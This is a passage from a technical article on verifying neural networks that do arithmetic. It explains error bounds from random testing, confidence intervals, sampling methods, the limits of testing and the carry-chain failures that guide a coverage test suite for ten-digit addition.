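# Verifying Arithmetic Learned by Neural Networks Across the Whole Input Range

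## What it means for learned arithmetic to be correct

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training a network to do arithmetic involves comparing its answers with the true sums or products on many examples and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. The trained network can score very well on problems that were not among the examples, but this does not show that it is always correct, because the possible problems vastly outnumber those anyone can try, and a wrong answer has the same form as a right one. Verifying learned arithmetic means establishing which inputs the network answers correctly, by testing, by checking every case or by mathematical proof.

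Even the strongest language models may get arithmetic wrong. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten of them on 220 sums and products, with up to 1,000 digits per number. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 217 right. Its three errors were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, and each was a complete answer with no sign that anything was wrong.

### From digits to an answer

A network that does arithmetic on written numbers receives symbols such as digits, a plus sign and an equals sign. Software turns each symbol into a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, applies some simple fixed functions and repeats this over several layers. It then produces a score, called a logit, for every symbol it could output, and the symbol with the highest logit is the output. If the answer has several digits, software appends each chosen symbol to the input and runs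 the network again to get the next one.

The smallest example of correct learned arithmetic is adding one column of a school addition. In Mohsenvand's system, built around a small language model called Qwen3.5-0.8B, one step takes an incoming carry, a top digit and a bottom digit. It outputs a single symbol from 0 to 19 that gives both the column's sum digit and its outgoing carry. For 7 + 8 with a carry of 1, the correct symbol is 16, meaning write 6 and carry 1. The model computes a logit for each of 248,320 symbols, and 16 must have the highest one.

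The margin measures by how much it does so:

margin = logit of the correct symbol − highest logit of any wrong symbol

A symbol is correct when its margin, the lead in logits over the highest-scoring alternative, is positive. An answer of several symbols is correct only if every symbol is, so its margin is the smallest among them. On the laptop where Mohsenvand ran the system, the smallest margin for addition was 3.02 logits, for the correct symbol 11 in 5 + 6 with no incoming carry.

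A conventional program for the same column would add the two digits and the carry, write the remainder after division by 10, and carry 1 if the total is 10 or more. Anyone can read and check those couple of lines of code. A trained network's rule is only implicit in the combined effect of its weights. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes the strategies that models learn in training as inscrutable to their developers.

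Researchers have recovered some of these rules by examining the inner workings of networks, and the rules vary widely. In small transformers (the network design behind today's language models), Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found something close to the school method: the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second works out where a carry is due and applies it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models instead represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it, a bit like turning the hands of a clock. The timing of the calculation also depends on the network. Experiments in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) that disabled parts of a small network step by step indicated that it calculates each digit of the answer one step before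 printing it. A learned rule may therefore be valid even if it is unlike anything a person would write, but it may also be only nearly valid, which is more troublesome.

A network's weights can be learned by training on examples or written directly by a person or a program. Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers, and ranks networks with learned and written weights separately. The leading hand-coded entry has 10 parameters and the leading trained one has 62. Written weights also need checking. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks from plain-language descriptions. In a network that names the day of the week, the model set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so the answer was a day off for every date.

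### Domain, specification and error

A claim that learned arithmetic is correct must specify its input domain, the full set of inputs the claim covers. In Papailiopoulos's contest, each number runs from 0 to 9,999,999,999, so there are 10¹⁰ choices for each and the domain contains 10²⁰ ordered pairs. Order matters because a trained network may give different answers to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Testing every pair at a billion pairs per second would take about 3,200 years.

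The definition of the domain must also specify how the numbers are written. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained a network that multiplied 2 × 2 correctly but failed when each 2 had 99 leading zeros. The zeros don't change the mathematical problem, but they do change the network's input, so a tester has to count the two versions as separate inputs.

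The specification defines exactly which output is correct for each input in the domain. Arithmetic is unusually easy to specify this way. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) points out that in image or speech recognition only the data define the right answer, whereas in rule-based tasks every well-formed input has a definite set of correct responses. Outside the domain there is no such standard, and the network usually gives no warning that an input falls there. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' calendar network returns a weekday even for a date it was not built to handle.

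With a domain and a specification in hand, errors can be counted. Exact-match accuracy is the share of tested problems on which every digit is right. Price and colleagues scored their network this way, so that one wrong digit in a 100-digit sum made the whole answer an error. The error count is the number of inputs in the domain that the network answers wrongly, and the error rate is the fraction it answers wrongly under a stated distribution, meaning a stated rule for how often each input turns up. When all inputs are equally likely, the two are tied together, as Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, set out:

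error rate = error count ÷ size of the domain

On a domain of 10²⁰ input pairs, an error rate of one in a million means 10¹⁴ wrong answers. Even a rate of 10⁻¹⁸, which is far too low for any test to detect, leaves 100 wrong answers.

Errors in addition often occur around carries. A carry chain is a run of adjacent columns through which a carry passes, as in 9999 + 1. A stratum is a class of inputs that share a feature, such as length or longest carry chain. Testers can sample each stratum separately.

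A certificate is a finite, checkable record that establishes correctness, or a bound on error, for every input in a stated domain. It might be a table of margins covering every possible case, or a proof about the weights. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis use the word more narrowly, for a set of worked examples that only the correct function in a given class fits. Such a set certifies a network only if the network belongs to that class. A verification method is sound if it never reports that a property is true when it is false. A sound method may still fail to reach a verdict on a correct network. Concluding that a network is correct everywhere because it passed every random test is not sound, however many tests there were.

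### Four claims

Reports that a network "can add" may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that the network is accurate on a test set. This claim covers only the problems in the set, and anyone who has them can check it. Papailiopoulos's contest uses 10,000 random pairs with a pass mark of 99%, plus ten edge cases. A network can get 100 of the random pairs wrong and still pass, and the whole test set covers only about one part in 10¹⁶ of the domain.

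A stronger claim is that the network is accurate on a stated distribution. This claim covers untested problems, so a test result is only evidence for it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, tested each of their networks on a million questions and described it as 99.999% accurate if it got fewer than ten wrong. They also reported confidence intervals. Their 5-digit task has 10¹⁰ possible questions. If all are equally likely, an error rate of one in 100,000 would mean 100,000 wrong answers.

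Then there is the claim that the network is correct on every input of a bounded domain. Here the error count is zero, and no distribution comes into it. György and colleagues call the corresponding goal exact learning, and the contrast with ordinary training fits in two lines, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

statistical learning: make the average loss over a distribution small

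exact learning: make the largest loss over all inputs zero

A single wrong answer barely changes the average loss, but it raises the maximum loss from 0 to 1. Some networks can be proved correct on every input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a network for the payment card checksum, written rather than trained, is correct on all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit strings.

The strongest claim is that the arithmetic is correct for inputs of every length. There are infinitely many such inputs, so a proof can't check each one and has to rely on how the computation is structured. Mohsenvand's proof relies on the fact that long addition repeats one small step with finitely many cases.

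Correctness at every length implies correctness on any bounded domain, which implies a zero error rate under any distribution on that domain and a perfect score on any test set drawn from it. None of the converse implications holds. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier one-layer network with 99% accuracy that correctly answers 045 + 046 as 0091 but gives 0901 for 555 + 446, where the right answer is 1001. The network decides whether a column produces a carry by looking only at that column's two digits. It detects the carry from 5 + 6 in the units, so it computes 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 in the tens and correctly writes 0. But 5 + 4 alone is only 9, so it misses the carry out of the tens and leaves the hundreds digit at 9. One such error shows that the network is not correct on all three-digit pairs, however high its accuracy.

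The 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of test problems. In uniformly random pairs, a column's digits sum to 10 or more in 45% of cases and to exactly 9 in 10%, so the pattern the network fails on appears at any given two neighbouring columns in 4.5% of pairs. A network that missed all of these could not reach 99% exact-match accuracy on uniform pairs. So either this network gets some of them right, or the 99% comes from a different mix of problems or more lenient scoring.

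Similarly, a network can be correct on a bounded domain and wrong outside it. One network written by Bhattacharjee and colleagues finds shortest paths by adding up the lengths of the links along a route. They proved that its output is exact when the true distance is at most 4,096 and wrong beyond that. On a chain of links of length 5, it is right up to link 819, at distance 4,095. From link 820 onward, where the true distance is 4,100 or more, it always outputs 4,096.

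### Exact answers and answers within a tolerance

An integer answer is either right or wrong. A network that outputs a real-valued quantity, such as an amount of tax, will seldom match the true value to the last decimal place, so the specification has to include a tolerance. It might require the output to be within one dollar of the true value for every input. This means bounding the worst-case error over the domain, which György and colleagues treat as the real-valued counterpart of exact learning. Bounding the average error is not enough, because the average could be one cent even if one taxpayer's bill were wrong by thousands of dollars.

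Bhattacharjee and colleagues' card-checksum network is exact, while their network for a 2024 tax schedule stays within $1.90 of the true tax for every income from $0 to $2 million. They proved this bound by checking only the breakpoints, because the schedule and the network are both linear between them. The evidence is weaker for five other tax schedules, which were invented. Those networks came within $0.11 of the true tax at every whole-dollar income in one run of the computation. This test is thorough, but it does not cover incomes with cents or a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order.

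A bound on a network's error can guarantee exact answers when software rounds the output to the nearest integer. If the true answer is an integer and the worst-case error before rounding is below 0.5, the rounded answer is exact.

### Which system is on trial

The same weights can be part of quite different systems, and a result about one of these systems does not carry over to another.

Under the strictest standard, the weights alone must do the arithmetic. Some code must still feed symbols in and collect the answer, so the standard needs a rule for what that code may do. Papailiopoulos requires it to be generic, meaning that someone could load different weights and use the identical code for an unrelated task. His rules exclude code that pairs up the digits or keeps track of the carry, because that code does part of the addition.

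A network may instead write out its working, often called a chain of thought, and read it back before answering. Each intermediate step then has to be right, or the network has to recover from the error, and the working has to end. In Mohsenvand's comparison, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems when it answered directly and only 3 when it wrote out its working. In all 217 failures, it reached its limit of 32,768 symbols before finishing.

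The same model solved all 220 when it was placed inside a conventional program, after Mohsenvand added extra trained weights amounting to 1.2% of the model. The program lays out the digits, gives the model one small step at a time and records its output. It copies digits where the procedure requires it but does not compute any digit of a result. Under Papailiopoulos's rule, this would not count as the weights alone doing the arithmetic. The guarantee covers the model's steps but assumes that the program around them is correct.

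Finally, a model can pass the whole calculation to a calculator, which then does the arithmetic. We then only need to verify that the model sends the right calculation and reproduces the result accurately. Mohsenvand measured the first of these with a conversational version of the model, which calls the step-by-step program much as another model would call a calculator. It set up the wrong computation for about 7% of the word problems in a held-out test.

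## What a random test proves about the error rate

A clean run on random problems puts a ceiling on how often a network can be wrong. Suppose the network answers a fraction p of the input domain wrongly, and a tester draws n problems at random, each draw independent of the others. Each problem comes out right with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n do is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a run of 10 problems is clean 90% of the time, so a clean run is very weak evidence. A run of 1,000 is clean only about once in 23,000 attempts. The usual convention is to rule out every p at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest p left over solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so

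upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a network answers n randomly drawn inputs without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on inputs drawn the same way is below about 3/n. Three hundred correct answers with no errors therefore bound the error rate at about 1%, and a million bound it at about three in a million. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

The 95% confidence level means that a network with an error rate above 3/n has at most a 5% chance of passing the test with no errors. It does not mean that a particular network that passes has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 3/n. That probability also depends on how plausible the various error rates were before the test.

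### Tests with failures

When k of the n answers are wrong, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. It uses the binomial formula for the probability of exactly k failures:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n problems fail. The two ends of a 95% interval are:

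upper end: the p at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance

lower end: the p at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance

With no failures, the lower end of the interval is 0. A tester who only wants an upper bound can then put the whole 5% on the upper side, which gives 3/n again.

Quirke and colleagues' label of 99.999% accuracy allows up to nine errors in a million questions. For a network with nine errors, the interval runs from 4.1 to 17.1 errors per million, so the network's true accuracy could be slightly below 99.999%.

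### What 100% means on AdderBoard

AdderBoard is Papailiopoulos's contest for small adding networks. In its April 2026 standings, the leading hand-coded and trained networks are both listed at 100% accuracy, meaning they got every test problem right. For the 10,000 random pairs, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0003. On a domain of 10²⁰ pairs, this still allows about 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong answers.

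The ten edge cases, which include boundary values and the longest possible carry chains, don't tighten this bound, because they weren't chosen at random. Each one shows only that the network is right on that input.

A network can reach the 99% pass mark even if its true error rate is above 1%. A trained entry with 95 parameters qualified at 99.03%, or about 97 errors in 10,000. The Clopper-Pearson interval for its error rate runs from 0.79% to 1.18%, so the true rate may well be above 1%. A network whose true error rate is exactly 1% passes slightly more than half the time.

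The accuracy column also mixes tests of different sizes. One hand-coded entry is listed at "~100%" based on 8,192 random problems that its author ran, and Papailiopoulos notes that nobody has yet checked it on the contest's own test. A trained entry is listed at 99.999%, which can't be a score out of 10,010, because a single error would lower it to 99.99%.

Papailiopoulos describes hand-coded entries as constructive proofs that a design can represent addition. A test score alone does not prove this. Someone would also have to show from the weights that the network adds every pair correctly, but the contest's rules require only code and test results.

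### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n bound applies to the distribution that the test problems came from. AdderBoard draws both numbers uniformly from its full range, so 81% of its pairs consist of two ten-digit numbers. Only one pair in 100 million has both numbers below a million. A network that got all of those pairs wrong would be useless for most everyday sums, but it would still have a 99.99% chance of making no errors on the random part of the test. To make a claim about everyday use, a tester has to draw problems from the same distribution as users' sums.

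The test problems also have to be drawn independently. A thousand variations on one sum may all pass or fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one test. For a language model that picks its output tokens partly at random, the error rate is an average over both problems and repeated runs, so repeating one problem many times measures only the error rate on that problem.

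Finally, the test must not have helped to choose the network. Suppose a developer tries m networks on the same n problems and keeps one that passes. The chance that at least one network with an error rate above p gets through is at most m × (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a corrected bound:

upper bound after choosing among m networks ≈ (3 + ln m) ÷ n

With 12 candidates and 10,000 problems, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.055%. With 1,000 candidates it is about 0.1%. The correction is mild because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but it is valid only if the developer counts every candidate tested and did not use the test problems to design them.

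*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 parameters that performs "perfect" ten-digit addition, based on a score of 10,010 out of 10,010 on AdderBoard's test script. Zarechnev and Claude (Anthropic's AI model, credited as co-author) started with a 242-parameter network and shrank it in twelve steps, each of which had to reach the same perfect score. The script uses a fixed, public random seed, so it produces the same 10,000 pairs every time. The final network was therefore tested on the same pairs that had been used to select the earlier designs. The twelve steps also leave out the designs that failed during the nine sessions of work. Zarechnev, who posts the code as evindor, describes the write-up there as a weekend project and not a real scientific paper.

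The network probably didn't just memorise the test, because its 57 parameters hold 1,824 bits at 32 bits each, while 10,000 ten-digit sums take up more than 300,000. If a developer fixed the design in advance, then searched all 2¹⁸²⁴ possible settings of the weights for one that passed, the correction for choosing would raise the bound on the error rate from 0.03% to about 12%. This is the worst case for the weights, and it shows that a very small network can't pass by memorising alone, though it doesn't rule this out for a large one.

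The obvious remedy is to test the finished network on fresh random pairs generated with a new seed. If it made no errors on a million pairs, we could say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about three in a million, however it was developed. The investment firm Paradigm runs a competition that is a near copy of AdderBoard. The rules in *About the Addition Competition* call the test set held-out but allow a new submission every ten minutes. If the problems stay the same between submissions, a contestant could try them 144 times a day.

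### The 220-problem comparison

Mohsenvand's comparison of language models avoids some of these weaknesses. He registered the test problems and the scoring rule in advance, and ran each model once on each problem. The test has 20 problems at each of eleven lengths: sums of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 digits, and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The table gives the number of correct answers for his own system (Sketchpad) and the three strongest of the ten other models.

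| System | Sums, 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums, 300 digits (20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) | All (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 60 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |

GPT-6.1 Sol got 3 of 220 problems wrong, a pooled error rate of 1.4% (95% interval 0.3% to 3.9%). All three errors were among the 40 longest sums, where the error rate was 7.5% (95% interval 1.6% to 20%). The pooled rate is therefore too high for a user with short sums and too low for one with very long sums. It is correct only for a user whose problems have the same mix of lengths as the test. Gemini 4 Argon's pooled score of 94% is even more misleading, because the model failed 11 of the 20 sums of 1,000 digits.

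The models also failed in different ways. Nine of Gemini's 13 errors occurred because it reached its output limit before finishing, which a user would notice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every reply, and their wrong answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

Sketchpad answered all 220 problems correctly, but the zero-failure bound still allows an error rate of up to 1.4%, almost exactly the rate GPT-6.1 Sol showed with its three errors. If the two systems were equally reliable, all three errors would fall on GPT-6.1 Sol by chance one time in eight. Mohsenvand himself says that differences of a few problems are within sampling variation. For sums of 1,000 digits, 20 correct answers out of 20 allow an error rate of up to 14%. The evidence that Sketchpad is exact comes mainly from a separate check of every step it can take, and the 220 problems add little to it.

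### Finding rare errors

Because the errors cluster at certain lengths, a tester learns more by controlling how many problems come from each. This is stratified sampling: the tester draws a set number of problems from each stratum and combines the results according to how common each stratum is in use:

overall error rate = sum over strata of (share of use × error rate in the stratum)

If 99% of a user's problems were sums of up to 100 digits and 1% were sums of 1,000 digits, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimated error rate would be 0.01 × 5% = 0.05%, instead of 1.4%.

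Stratified sampling is especially good at finding errors confined to a small class. On AdderBoard's domain, one in 10,000 pairs has both numbers below 100 million. A uniform draw of 10,000 pairs has a 37% chance of including none of these. If the tester reserves 100 of the 10,000 problems for this class, a network that gets half of the sums in this class wrong is almost certain to get at least one of the 100 wrong.

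If all 10,000 answers are right, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3.6% in the small class and below 0.037% everywhere else. Together, these bounds put the overall error rate below 0.038%. A plain random test would give a slightly tighter overall bound, 0.030%, but no useful bound on the small class.

Importance sampling takes this further. The tester draws from a different distribution, in which errors are more common, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the distribution of interest and q(x) its probability under the tester's distribution, then

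error rate = average over draws from q of [p(x) ÷ q(x), if the answer to x is wrong, and 0 otherwise]

Suppose small pairs make up 1 in 10,000 of all pairs, and a network gets 1% of them wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is one in a million, so 10,000 uniform draws have only a 1% chance of including an error. If the tester takes half the draws from the small pairs instead, about 50 errors appear. Each small pair is 5,000 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, so each error counts as 1/5,000 of an error. The 50 errors therefore count as 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 draws gives the correct rate of one in a million.

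However, importance sampling does not tighten the bound from a run with no errors. In this example, the remaining pairs come up half as often as they would under uniform sampling, so each error among them would count double. If all 10,000 answers are right, the bound on the overall error rate is 6/n instead of 3/n. No choice of q gives a bound below 3/n without further assumptions about where the errors are, because p(x) ÷ q(x) must be at least 1 for some inputs, and the errors might be among those inputs.

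Choosing q is hard when nobody knows where the errors are. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways of finding a good q automatically. They estimated how often random inputs would make small language models, with one to four layers, output a particular symbol. They chose symbols with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have found nothing.

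Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect a logit, to favour inputs that raised the chosen symbol's logit. Two other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal values or logits and extrapolated to the rare cases. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. But the scores make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities, which someone testing a new network would not have.

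Wu and Hilton also describe a case where importance sampling fails completely. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. The search would find no examples and estimate the probability of that output as zero, even though the true probability is easy to work out by treating the output as random. A learned adder is unlikely to be as bad as this, but an estimate of zero may still only mean that the search failed.

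Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that such zeros were common for the rarest symbols. Their alternative breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten given the stage before, the whole chain has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and a sampler can estimate each stage with a modest number of runs. For a network that adds, natural stages would be falling levels of the margin, ending where a wrong symbol scores higher than the correct one. However, their method samples from a fitted model of the network's internal values, not from real inputs, so the estimate will be wrong if the fit is poor in the tail.

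*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for language models that choose their output partly at random. The method starts many answers to the same prompt, copies the unfinished ones that look likely to end in the rare event, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the answers' weights at each stage so that the final estimate is correct on average, no matter how well it predicts which answers to copy. This could measure how often a model gets one particular sum wrong, but it doesn't help with a network that always gives the same answer to the same sum.

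*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to the scale of real use. It fits extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest values in a sample, to each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. The forecast depends on the test queries reflecting the rare cases, and the paper leaves checking this to future work. A learned adder could easily violate this assumption, for example by failing only on one pattern of carries that never came up in the test.

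### The limit of testing

Engineers met the same limit long before learned arithmetic, in software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same binomial formula. They point out that a program either meets its specification or doesn't, and that its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Their example is a system that handles ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which requires an error rate of at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At that rate, a tester running one copy in real time would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

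They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time drops to 1.3 years. Learned arithmetic is closer to this exception than a flight computer is, because a tester can run the network on many sums at once and an ordinary program can check the answers with very little computation. Even so, a year of tests with no errors, at a billion pairs a second, would not rule out about 9,500 wrong pairs on AdderBoard's domain.

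Fixing errors as they turn up does not get around the limit either. Butler and Finelli looked at reliability growth models, which predict a program's future error rate from how fast it has fallen as programmers removed bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a neural network to fix one error can also change its answers to other sums, so error-free test results from before the retraining are not evidence about the new weights.

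Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about complex software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered testing, reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice, and argued that even together these would not usually be enough to demonstrate extremely high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

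Random testing saves little or no work over checking every pair when the claim is zero errors. Bringing the 3/n bound down to one wrong pair in 10²⁰ takes 3 × 10²⁰ independent draws, three times as many as there are pairs. If exactly one pair is wrong and no pair is drawn twice, the chance of finding the error equals the share of pairs tested, so a 95% chance still requires testing 95% of all pairs.

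## Choosing test inputs to cover carries, lengths and boundary values

Neural networks trained to add often make errors on long carries, which rarely occur in uniformly random sums. A tester can instead choose inputs deliberately, so that every kind of sum likely to cause errors appears at least once.

The rarity of long carries follows from what happens in a single column. Two random digits fall into one of three classes:

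| Digits sum to | Probability | Carry out of the column |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0.45 | never |
| exactly 9 | 0.10 | only if a carry comes in |
| 10 or more | 0.45 | always |

A carry starts in a column of the last class and travels on only through columns whose digits sum to exactly 9. The probability that a carry starts in a given column and crosses the next k is therefore

0.45 × 0.1ᵏ

Each extra column a carry crosses makes the chain ten times rarer. In a ten-digit sum, a carry that crosses at least three columns can start in any of the lowest seven, so 10,000 random sums should contain about 10,000 × 7 × 0.45 × 0.001 ≈ 32 of them. The expected number of carries that cross at least six columns is 0.02. A carry that starts in the units and crosses all nine other columns occurs once in about 2.2 billion random sums, but 45 billion pairs in the domain produce such a carry.

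### The Neural GPU

Price and colleagues showed in 2016 that random tests can miss failures on long carries. They studied the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same few local operations repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it got more than 99% of random 100-digit sums exactly right. But most of the decimal adders they trained stopped working reliably once a carry had to travel more than six digits.

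Only about four in a million random 100-digit sums contain a carry that crosses seven or more columns, so a network could get all of those wrong and still score 99.9996% on random sums.

To see how common the fault was, they trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and measured the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, this was between 7 and 9 digits. Nearly all the others reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs. Adding long carries to the training examples helped only up to the length of the training numbers. The networks then usually handled carries of 20 digits but not of 30.

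Multiplication had similar problems. A network with under 1% error on random 100-digit numbers failed much more often when the product was a large power of ten or one less than that. When single-digit factors were padded with leading zeros, as in the 2 × 2 failure, one network got 38 of the 100 products wrong. Price and colleagues also list 2 × 1, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 as wrong, and 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 as right. Networks from different starting points failed on different padded products, so averaging several networks could remove this fault, but all of them failed on long carries.

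### Where later networks fail

Transformers have since replaced the Neural GPU, but their errors also cluster. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sums of up to five digits, and all of them scored 100% in that range. On longer sums, one of the better designs scored 99.9% at 10 digits, 97.2% at 15 and 21.3% at 20. Testing only up to 15 digits would have given little warning of that drop.

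They also looked at a network that got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures occurred in sums with at least three carries, at least two of them in neighbouring columns. Additional carries made no difference. This is weaker evidence about carry chains than it seems, because fewer than one random 20-digit sum in 1,000 has under three carries, so a random test contains very few easy sums for comparison. Counting neighbouring carries also combines two kinds of carry. In 555 + 555, every column produces its own carry, so the network can find each one without looking at the column before. The carry in 999 + 1 starts in the units column and has to pass through the others, which makes it much harder to detect.

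The network's wrong answers usually had only a few incorrect digits, but these were mostly the first two, which most affect the size of the answer.

Errors can also cluster where training examples are scarce. In *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained networks to read a picture of a sum and choose the answer from a list. In one run with numbers up to 99, the network made 30 errors, all close to 0 + 0. Few sums have very small answers, so there were few training pictures of them. In another experiment, they withheld every sum involving 33 to 37 or 62 to 68. Most of the resulting errors were too low by exactly 10, which suggests the network had missed a carry.

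In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), Wen, Zhu and colleagues give the most detailed account of carry errors in a language model. They asked Qwen3-4B to add three long numbers in each of 10,000 problems. The model writes the leading digit first, so at each column it has to work out the incoming carry from digits it has not yet added. Most of its wrong digits were off by one.

Wen and colleagues explain these errors with a quantity they call the carry potential:

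carry potential = total of everything to the right of the column ÷ place value of the column

For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, this is (23 + 92 + 36) ÷ 100 = 1.51. The true incoming carry is the whole-number part, 1. They propose that the model estimates the potential with some random noise and then rounds down, so it makes an error when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If d is the fractional part of the potential and σ the typical size of the noise, then

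probability of an error = Q(d ÷ σ) + Q((1 − d) ÷ σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit to the model's off-by-one errors has σ ≈ 0.05. At a potential of 1.5, an error is then almost impossible. At 1.1 its probability is about 2%, and at 1.01 it is 42%. The curve accounts for 80% of the variation in the observed error rate. With five numbers to add, σ rises to 0.25, and even the safest sums go wrong about 5% of the time.

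A further experiment suggests that carries are the main weakness. Wen and colleagues read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal values and used them to correct its output, after which 86.7% of digits were correct. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

If a network that adds two numbers estimates carries in this way, long chains will be its hardest cases. When a carry has crossed k columns, the potential is less than 10⁻ᵏ above 1. When k columns in a row each sum to nine and no carry comes in, the potential is at most 10⁻ᵏ below 1. These near misses are just as risky, so a good test set needs both kinds of input. For example, the potential for the thousands column is 1.000 in 1,995 + 2,005 = 4,000 and 0.999 in 1,995 + 2,004 = 3,999, and the network has to distinguish the two to get both sums right.

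### A coverage suite for ten-digit addition

The following set of tests covers the known trouble spots for two numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999.

| Group | Number of sums | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Local cases | 200 | Every digit pair, with and without an incoming carry, in every column |
| Column patterns | 59,049 | Every sequence of the three column classes |
| Boundary values | 441 | All ordered pairs of numbers taken from 0, 1, 9, 10, 99, 100 and so on up to 9,999,999,999 |
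| Lengths | 10,000 | 100 sums for each combination of lengths, from 1 + 1 digits to 10 + 10 digits |
| Repeated digits | 100 | Sums such as 7,777,777,777 + 2,222,222,222 |

When adding two numbers of up to ten digits, the units column has 100 possible digit pairs and no incoming carry. Each of the other nine columns has 100 pairs with an incoming carry and 100 without, so there are 100 + 9 × 200 = 1,900 local cases. Each sum tests one case in every column, and 200 well-chosen sums can cover them all because exactly half of a column's 200 cases produce a carry, which gives the next column the 100 carries and 100 non-carries it needs. Random testing also works well, since 2,100 random sums have about a 95% chance of covering every case.

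**Column patterns.** Each of the ten columns belongs to one of three classes, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns. The pattern determines where every carry starts and stops. A program builds one test per pattern by picking a random digit pair of the right class for each column. The suite contains 108 sums in which a carry crosses six or more columns, along with every near miss. 10,000 uniformly random sums would cover only about 6,200 of the patterns.

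The boundary group includes 9,999,999,999 + 1, which has the longest possible carry, and 9,999,999,999 + 9,999,999,999, which has the largest answer. It also includes each unequal pair in both orders. Lengths need their own group because uniform sampling pairs a ten-digit number with a one-digit number only about once in 560 million draws.

**Leading zeros.** If the domain allows both 7 and 0000000007, the tester has to run the suite in both forms.

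The whole suite has 69,790 sums, about seven times as many as AdderBoard's test.

### When one test can stand for a class

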